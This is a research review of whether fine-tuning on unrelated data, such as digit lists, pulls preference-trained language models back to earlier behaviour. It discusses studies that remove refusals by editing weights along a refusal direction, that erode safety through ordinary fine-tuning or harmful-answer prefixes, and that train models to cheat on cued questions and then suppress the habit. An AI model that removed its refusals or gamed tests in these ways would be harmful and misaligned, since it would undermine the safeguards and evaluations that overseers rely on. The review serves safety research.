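Data without opinions can still change a model's opinions if another model wrote it. Liu and colleagues trained student models on an opinionated teacher's answers to ordinary tasks, and the students picked up the teacher's opinions even though the data contained no opinion questions. The closest evidence for digits is about models' favorite animals, which changed only slightly when the models trained on number lists they had generated themselves. Nobody seems to have run the same test on political opinions.

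### Trained character traits

Developers also use preference training to give an assistant a character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method for this in *Open Character Training* and used it to create 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one. A larger model plays the character from a short description, and the smaller model learns by DPO to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The smaller model then writes reflections about itself and conversations with itself, and is trained on 12,000 of them by SFT.

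To measure character, the team gives the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model reads the answer and identifies the trait. After 25,000 such choices, each of about 150 traits gets a rating like those used for chess players. Character training raised the average correlation between the trait rankings of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 0.44 to 0.87, so the three models ended up with nearly the same character.

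Maiya and colleagues tested whether the characters survive hostile prompts, but not whether they survive further fine-tuning. Their character models and the original chat models are public, so someone could train the character models on digits and measure the traits again. If the traits reverted, the correlation between the three models' rankings should fall back toward 0.44. If all three models instead changed in the same way, they would probably be learning something from the digits.

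In another set of experiments, researchers used a small set of examples to give a model one of seven traits, such as mystical bliss, superstitious optimism or sycophancy. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on that model's output, trained another fresh copy on the first copy's output, and so on. The trait usually faded or stayed level. It grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with base models trained on documents.

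Every round began with a fresh copy of the starting model, so only the data could carry the trait forward. These results therefore don't show trained models returning to their starting point. If each round passed on 80% of the trait (an invented figure), about a third would remain after five rounds, even though no model had lost any of it during its own training.

Continual DPO was the exception, strengthening the traits across many settings. Each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to those of the starting model. The growth isn't surprising, since this training directly rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point. It nearly disappeared when the researchers restarted each round from the original model, and continued SFT without restarts did not produce it.

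### Built-in brevity and missing refusals

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reversion directly. They changed a behavior in five chat models, fine-tuned them on ordinary data, and compared the fine-tuned models with the originals.

They made the first change by editing the weights instead of training. To find an internal direction $d$ that corresponds to a behavior, they compared the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behavior with its activations on prompts that don't. They then edited the weight matrices that write to those activations:

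$$W' = W \pm a\, d d^{\top} W$$

With the minus sign and $a = 1$, the edited matrix writes nothing along $d$. With the plus sign, it writes more along $d$ than before. The team used the minus sign to remove refusals and the plus sign to shorten answers. It then trained all the weights for 1,024 steps of SFT on OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused and its average answer length in tokens when asked to be brief.

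| Model | Refusals: original | Edited | After SFT | Length: original | Edited | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 |

Refusals returned in every model, on average 69% of the way. Glass and colleagues attribute this to the OpenOrca data, because they estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the share of refusals. If so few refusals are enough to bring the behavior back, the OpenOrca data is far from empty with respect to refusals.

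The brevity results fit less well with a general return to original behavior. Answer length moved 71% of the way back in Qwen and all the way back in SOLAR, but the three Llama models kept their short answers, and two of them became even briefer. So the same training undid one edit in the Llama models but not the other. The team reports how SFT affected refusals in unedited models, but not how it affected answer length. If OpenOrca teaches short answers, the Llama results may reflect the data more than the durability of the edit.

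Compared with the original model, the edited SOLAR appears to have reverted completely, since both behaviors ended within two points or two tokens of the original. But the same training raised an unedited copy's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, well above the edited model's final rate.

In every run, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights, even where refusal came back, so refusal must have returned through a different mechanism. It was probably easier to recover than a behavior that long training had removed, because the edit blocked one direction and left most of the rest of the network unchanged.

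In a separate test with about 420 steps of RLHF, both edits lasted. The average refusal rate rose only from 6% to 7%, and answers stayed as short as before. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF weakens the edits less than SFT does.

### Suppressed habits

A tendency to return to earlier behavior would matter most for bad habits that developers thought they had removed. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models such a habit, trained it away and then trained the models on something else.

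The habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts included a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it, and the models learned to follow the cue. The cheating rate is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted answer when the cue is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. After the models learned the habit, the rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% for Qwen3-4B.

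The team tried several ways of removing the habit, including SFT on honest answers and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. A third method, PEARL, is the team's own version of GRPO in which the model also practices recovering from half-finished cheating answers. The team then trained the models on 6,000 examples of worked reasoning unrelated to the cues. The table shows the cheating rate before and after this last step, averaged over three seeds.

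| Clean-up method | GPT-OSS-20B: before | After | Qwen3-4B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

If training generally pulled models back to the previous stage, the rates should have risen toward 70%. For GPT-OSS after SFT clean-up, the reversion fraction is

$$R = \frac{5.9 - 11.1}{5.9 - 70.3} \approx 0.08$$

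$R$ is 0.26 when measured against the original model's 26.1%. Five of the six rates rose, so a small return is possible. But the test has only 200 questions, and a 5.2-point increase means the model cheated on about five or six more of them. By comparison, 2,000 examples of the original cheating raised the same model's rate to 35.5%.

The Qwen models give stronger evidence against a pull back toward the original model's behavior. GRPO had failed to remove the habit of cheating from one of them, leaving its rate at 74.8%. Training on the reasoning data then cut that rate to 5.2%, far below the original model's 19.8%. The three Qwen models started this stage at very different rates and finished within about a point of each other, so their final behavior seems to have depended much more on the new data than on their earlier training.

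An earlier round of experiments, apparently from the same project, fits this explanation. Two smaller models learned one of three cheating habits and went through one of five clean-up methods. They then trained by SFT on ordinary multiple-choice questions, not on the worked reasoning of the later paper. Before this last step, their average cheating rates ranged from 47% to 89%, depending on the clean-up method. Afterward, all five averages were between 33% and 36%. A model that had never learned the habit finished at 28 to 30% after the same training. The earlier round therefore found a fall where the published paper mostly found a slight rise, but in both cases the models ended up at similar rates when they started far apart. (The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because both the later training data and the tests differed.)

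This is evidence against a general pull backward that acts regardless of what the new data contain. It doesn't rule out a weaker pull that the new data overcame. For example, worked reasoning shows a model solving problems honestly, which competes with following a cue, whereas digits would not.

He et al. also ran the test with emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. SFT on general safety data cut this to 3.6%, and the later reasoning training cut it to 0.9%. In another run, they reduced the misalignment using reinforcement learning with scores from a judge model, which is close to RLHF. After the reasoning training, the misalignment rate rose from 0.25% to 0.38%, a difference of one answer in 800.

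One result from the earlier experiments suggests the opposite. DPO usually failed to remove the cheating habits, but in one GPT-OSS-20B run it cut the cheating rate from 99% to 31%. After a second round of DPO, which favored correct over incorrect answers, the rate rose to 90.5%. This is the clearest case of a habit returning after preference training had suppressed it, with $R$ at about 0.88. Because it is a single run and the later data came from the same kind of multiple-choice test, it doesn't show what unrelated data would do. It does justify repeating the experiment with digits in place of the second round.

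### The behaviors compared

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on refusals and favorite animals. An empty cell means nobody seems to have measured that behavior after unrelated training.

| Behavior | Later training | Direction of change | Earlier checkpoint compared? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Instructions and code | Fewer refusals | No | Strong |
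| Hostility to humans | Good advice and correct code | Almost none | No | Strong for advice, weaker for code |
| Deception | Good advice and correct code | Slightly less | No | Moderate |
| Sycophancy | Good advice and correct code | None on average | No | Moderate |
| Implanted hostile persona | Benign examples or worked reasoning | Fades or stays low | Yes, the original model | Moderate, but the data may be the cause |
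| Favorite animals | Number lists | Small after own lists, larger after random numbers | No | Moderate |
| Political opinions | Sports preferences | No clear direction | No | Weak |
| Trained character traits | | | | |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | | | | |
| Built-in brevity | Ordinary instructions | Kept in three models, mostly or fully lost in two | Yes, the original model | Moderate, with a control missing |
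| Built-in loss of refusals | Ordinary instructions with a few refusals | Refusals mostly return | Yes, the original model | Moderate |
| Suppressed cheating | Worked reasoning | Slight rise after a successful clean-up, large fall after a failed one | Yes, the original model and the cheating one | Moderate |
| Cheating suppressed by DPO | More DPO on similar questions | Almost full return | Yes, the original model and the cheating one | Very weak, one run |

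## Why unrelated training could pull a model back

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning doesn't refer to any earlier checkpoint. So if training on digits returns a model to its earlier behavior, the weight changes that help it predict digits must also undo part of its preference training. We can write down exactly when this happens for a single small step, but not for hundreds of steps, and researchers have proposed several theories of what to expect over that many.

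### The condition for one step

Let $d$ be the change that preference training made to the weights, so that the preference-trained model has weights $\theta = \theta_{\text{earlier}} + d$. Let $L$ be the loss on the new data and $g = \nabla L(\theta)$ its gradient. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta g$. This step goes back along $d$ if its product with $d$ is negative:

$$-\eta\, g \cdot d < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g \cdot d > 0$$

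If we instead moved the model slightly further along $d$, by $\epsilon d$, the loss would change by about $\epsilon\, g \cdot d$. So the step moves the model back along $d$ only if moving it slightly further along $d$ would make the new data harder to predict. For a model with public checkpoints, anyone could test this without training by moving the weights 1% further along $d$ and measuring the loss on digits.

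Here is an example with two weights. The earlier checkpoint is at $(0, 0)$ and preference training moved the model to $(2, 1)$, so $d = (2, 1)$. The loss on the new data is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 2)^2$$

At $(2, 1)$ the gradient is $(2, -2)$, and $g \cdot d = 4 - 2 = 2$. This is positive, so the step moves the model back along $d$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the model moves to $(1.8, 1.2)$, and the reversion fraction $R$, computed on weights, is 0.04. Only 10% of the squared length of the step lies along $d$, and the other 90% is perpendicular to it.

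If training continues, the model ends at $(1, 2)$, where the loss is zero. $R$ is then 0.2, but the model is as far from the earlier checkpoint as it was at the start ($\sqrt{5}$). The earlier checkpoint has a higher loss on the new data than the preference-trained model (5 compared with 2), so a step can move the model back toward a checkpoint that is worse at the new task. Other data can push the model further along $d$. For example, if the loss were lowest at $(3, 2)$, the gradient would be $(-2, -2)$ and $g \cdot d$ would be $-6$.

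A training step can move the weights back toward the earlier checkpoint and still strengthen a behavior that preference training added. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is $w_1 + 2w_2$, which was 0 at the earlier checkpoint and 4 after preference training. After the first step in the example, it is $1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2$, so refusals have become stronger even though the weights have moved back. In general, a small step changes a behavior $B$ by about $-\eta\, g \cdot \nabla B$, and $g \cdot \nabla B$ can differ in sign from $g \cdot d$.

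The Adam optimizer and its variant AdamW change the condition, because they divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, every weight moves by about $\eta$ whether its gradient is large or small. The step then goes back if

$$\sum_i d_i \,\text{sign}(g_i) > 0$$

For data whose loss is lowest at $(1.5, 2.5)$, the gradient $g$ at $(2, 1)$ is $(1, -3)$. Plain gradient descent moves the model further along $d$, because $g \cdot d = 2 - 3 = -1$. Adam moves it back, because using only the signs of $g$'s components gives $2 - 1 = 1$. Whether the same data reverses or extends preference training can therefore depend on the optimizer.

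### Favorite numbers and refusals

For digits, whether the condition holds depends on how preference training changed the model's choice of numbers, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose preference training raised the chance of picking 7 from 10% to 50%. If 7 made up 70% of the new data, fine-tuning would raise that chance further. Uniform random digits would lower it, as in the earlier example with three numbers.

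Refusals might still not weaken, because the vector $d$ contains everything that preference training changed, and the part that concerns numbers could account for the whole positive product. Refusals would weaken too only if they depend on some of the same weights. This could happen if preference training made the model more certain of its outputs in general, which would strengthen both favorite numbers and standard refusals. Training on random digits might then weaken both. This seems to me the most plausible way for random digits to affect refusals, but it is untested.

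### A measurement of the direction

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, came closest to measuring the condition on real models. They compared the gradient of each of 500 Dolly examples with the direction from the chat model's weights back to the base model's. The cosine similarity was only about 0.006 over all the weights, so in each part of the network they looked at the 1,000 weights that differed most between the two models. In one set of last-layer attention weights in a Qwen2.5 model, the similarity was 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those with medium-sized gradients. It was close to zero in the middle layers.

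By Bach and colleagues' own definitions, the positive values imply that training moves the model away from the base model, because it subtracts a gradient that points toward the base model. They read the values as preliminary support for a pull back toward the base model, which would be right only if they actually measured the update and not the gradient. The sign also varies, and was negative in a Llama model, where the corresponding weights had a similarity of $-0.029$ for the examples with the largest gradients.

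Their measurements of the models' outputs are better evidence. They trained chat models on 3,000 Dolly examples with either the largest or mid-sized gradients, then measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the two original models.

| Model and training examples | Divergence from base model | Divergence from chat model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
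| Qwen2.5 7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closer to the base model and less safe. These examples had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, and many were classification tasks or questions about a given text. A chat model would answer at more length, so its trained style makes these examples harder to predict. Under the first-order condition, training on such examples should move the model back toward the base model.

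Number lists are also terse, so they might have a similar effect on a model that tends to add a greeting or an explanation. But a large gradient on each example isn't enough to produce this effect, because the gradients on a model's own number lists can also be large, and they cancel on average.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for a general pull toward earlier behavior. It calls this pull elasticity and attributes it to the size of the pretraining data.

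Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so better prediction means better compression. Suppose that one model has to compress three datasets: a large one of pretraining text, a small one of alignment examples and an even smaller one of new data. With sizes $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$, the ideal model's probability for a response is an average weighted by size:

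$$p = \frac{N_1 p_1 + N_2 p_2 + N_3 p_3}{N_1 + N_2 + N_3}$$

Ji and colleagues derive that, as the new data grows, compression of the alignment data changes about $N_1/N_2$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining text, where $N_1$ is the size of the pretraining text and $N_2$ is the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining text were 10,000 times larger, compression of the alignment data would change about 10,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force barely stretches the stiff spring (the pretraining text) but greatly stretches the soft one (the alignment data).

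Applying this theorem to digits raises several problems. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning uses only the new data. The pretraining text affects fine-tuning only through the weights it produced, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to compress that text.

The proof also assumes that every response has some probability in every dataset, and that these probabilities are independent and follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Lists of digits and refusals hardly overlap at all. If the datasets had no responses in common, a refusal from the alignment data would have probability $N_2 p_2 / (N_1 + N_2 + N_3)$, and adding the new data would raise its loss by

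$$\log\left(1 + \frac{N_3}{N_1 + N_2}\right)$$

The loss on pretraining text would rise by exactly the same amount. The larger dataset would then have no advantage, so the compression argument gives no reason to expect a return for data unlike anything in the other two sets.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. In the theorem, a normalized compression rate rises for both datasets as the new dataset grows. Ji and colleagues describe a higher rate as worse, but under their formula a higher rate means better compression. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that new data makes the alignment data slightly easier to predict.

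The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers generated by the others. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower when a later checkpoint learned from an earlier one than when an earlier one learned from a later one. They conclude that going back is easier than going forward. However, the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

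In the second experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models with more positive training scored higher at first and lower after the negative training. This is the most striking evidence for elasticity, because one would expect more positive training to have a more lasting effect. The scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

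However, all of these second-stage datasets taught the opposite of the first stage, so the fall could come from what the data taught rather than from a pull toward pretraining. None of these experiments used unrelated data. Cao and colleagues' exam-question runs hardly affected refusals, which is evidence against a strong pull that acts regardless of what the new data contains.

### A pull that depends on the current model

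Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same rebound without dataset sizes. They follow how each training step changes the probability $S$ that a model behaves in a given way, such as refusing a harmful request. For an answer of a single token, their result is

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\,(a - b)^{\top} K\,(q - p)$$

Here $a$ is the model's distribution over tokens when it refuses, and $b$ is its distribution when it doesn't. The model's overall distribution is $p$, and the training data's is $q$. The matrix $K$ measures how much changing one token's score during training changes the scores on the test question. Huang and colleagues call the part with $q$ the driving force and the part with $-p$ the rebound force.

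Despite its name, the rebound force has a formula that doesn't include any earlier checkpoint. In the simplest case, $K$ is the identity matrix, and refusals and other answers are equally concentrated on a few tokens. The force is then proportional to $1 - 2S$, so it lowers a refusal rate of 90%, raises one of 10%, and is zero at 50%. In a model whose earlier refusal rate was near 50%, this would look like a return to earlier behavior, whatever had happened during its earlier training.

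The two forces also cancel when a model trains on its own samples, because then $q = p$. Both forces depend on $K$, so training on digits can affect refusals only if training on a request for numbers changes the scores on a harmful request. The formula doesn't show how large that effect is.

The theory predicts a stronger rebound when a model's refusals are all alike. To test this, Huang and colleagues briefly instruction-trained base models on Alpaca, then taught some to refuse with one fixed sentence and others to refuse in ten different styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca again. Among models at the same level of safety, those with more uniform refusals lost them faster in both cases.

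Huang and colleagues treat Alpaca as unrelated to safety, but the models were also trained on it in their first stage. Repeating that data could by itself return a model to that stage. Replacing Alpaca with random digits in the same experiment would be a much better test of near-empty data.

They also found that a model can return to its earlier behavior without returning to its earlier state. They trained Gemma 2 2B to give safe answers, trained it on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the starting level, and then measured how well it predicted the safe answers from the first stage. In one run with 1,024 steps of safety training, the average log-probability per token was $-1.041$, compared with $-1.376$ in the original model, so each token was about 40% more probable on average. Some of this gain may come from the unsafe training, which used similar prompts. But models with longer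 safety training also relearned safe behavior faster, so a reversion fraction of 1 on safety would have hidden a real difference.

### Preference training as a thin layer

On the wrapper account, fine-tuning leaves a model's older abilities in place and adds a small mechanism that controls when the model uses them. If later training disables the mechanism, the older behavior comes back. Huang and colleagues mention the related superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that alignment mostly changes a model's style rather than its core abilities. They also describe evidence from unlearning, where developers train a model to stop expressing certain knowledge. Further training on a small amount of loosely related, harmless text can bring the knowledge back, so unlearning seems to have hidden it rather than removed it.

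The wrapper account predicts what a model will do once the wrapper fails, but not which data will make it fail. By the first-order condition, training on digits can weaken a wrapper only if the wrapper affects how the model predicts those digits. A wrapper that adds a friendly introduction to every answer makes a bare list of numbers less likely, so training on such lists should weaken it. A wrapper that responds only to harmful requests doesn't affect how the model predicts the lists, so their gradient doesn't change it in any consistent direction. Together, the account and the condition predict that near-empty data should change a model's style sooner than its refusals, and that any behavior the model loses should be replaced by that of an earlier checkpoint.

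Another account is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, which is called shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base version, token by token, on harmful requests. The KL divergence between them was about 1.8 at the first tokens of the answer and fell to about 0.5 later. When forced to begin with four tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to comply in 47.5% of cases.

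The team attributes the pattern to stronger training gradients on early tokens. A simpler cause may also contribute. Once an answer begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model will usually continue it as a refusal, so safety training has little left to change in the later tokens.

Shallow alignment would make refusals fragile because so much depends on one choice. Suppose that a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, and that fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of that opening by 2. The rate falls to 87%:

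$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times e^{-2} \approx 6.6, \qquad \frac{6.6}{1 + 6.6} \approx 0.87$$

Near-empty data could weaken preference-trained behavior if it teaches the model a new way to start its answers, as number lists might. Data whose answers start in varied, ordinary ways should do less damage.

The few-token account predicts a loss of refusals but not a general return to an earlier checkpoint. Behaviors that depend on the whole answer, such as its length or tone, should mostly survive. Supplying the first words of a refusal should also restore the refusal, as it often did in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

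### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long older abilities last beneath new behavior. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, which builds each sequence by repeatedly expanding symbols into pairs of other symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions. The team then deleted three and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining three.

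The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their own sequences. But when given a sequence that contained those rules, they could still interpret the rules and predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by the difference between a steady push and random noise. Under Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. After $t$ steps, the weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the steps all go in the same direction, but only about $\eta \sqrt{t}$ if their directions are random. For 400 steps, these distances are about $400\eta$ and $20\eta$.

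The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a steady push and $1/\eta^2$ for noise. The team trained models at three learning rates and found that the behavior faded on the timescale expected from a steady push, while the underlying ability faded on the one expected from noise. They also changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing against the deleted rules once these had become unlikely enough. The underlying ability still faded on the same schedule, as expected if noise was the cause.

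A model trained on English and French text showed a similar separation when its training continued in English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only later. When the team reintroduced French before that deterioration, the model recovered it immediately.

This supports part of the wrapper account, since the older ability stayed available beneath the new behavior. If preference training suppresses behavior in the same way, a finished chat model may still contain what it needs to act like an earlier checkpoint. But near-empty data would bring that behavior back only if its updates consistently pushed the model toward it. Once the model has learned the distribution of random digits, the remaining updates are noise with no preferred direction, so they should eventually damage old and new behaviors alike. Weight decay, which many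 versions of Adam include, doesn't push the model back either, because it pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward an earlier checkpoint.

The grammar experiment doesn't directly model digit training, because its second stage used a narrower version of the original data rather than unrelated data, and its models had not been preference-trained.

### Which accounts predict a return

| Account | Expected effect of near-empty data | Return or loss |
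|---|---|---|
| First-order condition | Depends on whether preference training made the data harder to predict | Either |
| Elasticity | A pull toward the distribution learned from the larger dataset | Return, usually toward the base model |
| Rebound force | Strong habits weaken, if digits affect the relevant prompts at all | Loss, which can look like a return |
| Wrapper | Older behavior reappears where the data disables the wrapper | Return, but only for the affected behaviors |
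| Few-token safety | Refusals weaken if the data changes how answers begin | Loss, mainly of refusals |
| Two timescales | Little change at first, then slow damage from noise | Loss |

OLMo 3 7B Instruct could help separate these accounts, because it would refuse slightly more often if it lost only what DPO had added. Elasticity toward the base model would instead make it refuse less often and shift its other behaviors broadly. If it refused less often but its tone, answer length and rate of giving in stayed the same, the few-token account would fit best.

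## What changes inside the network

A lower refusal rate can have different internal causes. The model may no longer recognize that a request is harmful, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. Researchers can distinguish these cases by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at every layer. They have done this after fine-tuning on instructions, code and mathematics, but apparently not after fine-tuning on digits.

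### Frozen and refitted probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a hidden state $h$ and gives it a score:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low, and leave the language model itself unchanged. They can then measure how far apart the two groups are, relative to the spread $\sigma$ within each group:

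$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean score}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

After fine-tuning, researchers can keep the old $w$ and $b$ (a frozen probe) to test whether the original way of reading the distinction still works, or fit new ones (a refitted probe) to test whether any linear reading would work.

For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, with a spread of 0.5 in every direction. Harmless requests average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones $(2, 0)$, so a probe that reads the first number has a $d'$ of 4. If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to $(1, 1.7)$, the frozen probe's $d'$ falls to 2. A refitted probe reads along the new direction and gets almost 4, because the two groups are still about as far apart. If the harmful average had moved to $(1, 0)$, both probes' $d'$ would have fallen to 2.

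A probe shows that information is present in a readable form. It doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Requests that stay recognizable

Cao and colleagues fitted probes on the eight chat models from their refusal tests and applied them, without refitting, to 138 fine-tuned versions. Of these, 120 came from the 200-step adapter runs on five harmless datasets, and 18 had all their weights updated on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca. The team counted a run as weakening refusal if it raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 runs met that threshold.

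The team read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request. They also read them at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of the assistant's turn, because the model computes the first token of its answer there.

At the end of the request, the separation measured by the frozen probes was between 97% and 113% of its original value in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, much of the separation disappeared. The table gives the median share that remained, with a probe for request length, an unrelated property, as a control.

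| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refitted | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The refitted probe recovered about half of the loss at the template, so fine-tuning partly rearranged the information and partly shrank the distinction itself. The length probe also got worse at the template in every run, even where refusals survived. Some of the change at the template is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, which any study of near-empty data would need to subtract.

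Harmfulness scores fell for harmful requests and stayed about the same for harmless ones. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones 1, the harmful requests that the weakened models complied with had a median score of 0.39 at the template, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Alpaca, the score of a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information still scored near 1, and the model refused it.

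To see when the change happens, the team tracked 40 of the adapter runs, one for each combination of model and dataset. Refusals had weakened by the end of 22 of them.

| Training step | Separation left at the template, 22 weakened runs | Separation left, 18 other runs | Rise in harmful compliance, weakened runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 18 |
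| 100 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 22 |

At each of the four later checkpoints, runs with less remaining separation tended to have larger increases in compliance (Spearman rank correlations between $-0.83$ and $-0.75$). Most of the internal change came in the first 25 steps, before most of the change in behavior. That order doesn't show that one caused the other, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. A hidden state may have to move a long way before the most probable first word switches from a refusal to an answer, so behavior could lag even if both changes had a common cause.

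The size of the loss also can't be compared directly between models. Qwen3 32B kept 57 to 76% of its separation in runs that weakened refusal, while five Gemma runs that raised compliance by at most 8 points kept only 42 to 50%. The probes were also less accurate on requests from sources they hadn't been trained on. On those requests, the weakened models kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% at the template. The loss was still larger at the template, but recognition of harm wasn't perfectly preserved.

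In a test of fine-tuning on digits, the template probe could detect a small internal shift that a refusal rate may miss, and it would need only a single pass over each request. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may still refuse about 99% after such a shift.

### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues describe refusal as routing. In their account, the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal.

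One experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra refusal training and then full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The researchers first used a logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer to see which words already score highest there. At each layer, they compared the highest score among typical refusal words with the highest among typical compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, making compliance the more likely output.

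Copying the final layer's hidden state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance scores. This does not show which layers caused the change, because only a normalization and the output matrix follow the final layer, so copying its state must transfer nearly all of the original model's preference for the first word of the answer. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which suggests that late computation contributes to the change.

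The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model that could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would probably need more. But ten examples might also teach a model to refuse harmless requests too, and the team's multiple-choice benchmarks of general ability wouldn't show that.

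### The geometry account

Some directions in weight space affect a model's refusals much more than others. The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes which ones. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small $\Delta$, the average KL divergence between the original model's answers and the new model's is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

When researchers compute $F$ on safe answers to harmful requests, a direction with a large value is "sharp", meaning that a small step along it changes those answers a lot. The network has billions of weights but only a few sharp directions, so a random step should almost always move very little along them.

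Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning hits them anyway because its path curves. An example with two weights shows how. Suppose that refusals depend only on $w_2$, with a safety loss of $50\,w_2^2$, and that the fine-tuning loss is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = -w_1 - 0.1\, w_1 w_2$$

At the starting point $(0, 0)$, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training at first changes only $w_1$ and seems harmless. But as $w_1$ grows, the gradient's second component becomes $-0.1\,w_1$, and training starts to change $w_2$ too. After training time $t$ (learning rate times steps), $w_1$ is about $t$ and $w_2$ is about $0.05\,t^2$. The safety loss is then about $0.125\,t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, for example from 0.125 at $t = 1$ to 2 at $t = 2$. If the gradient had pointed along $w_2$ from the start, doubling the time would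 only have quadrupled the loss.

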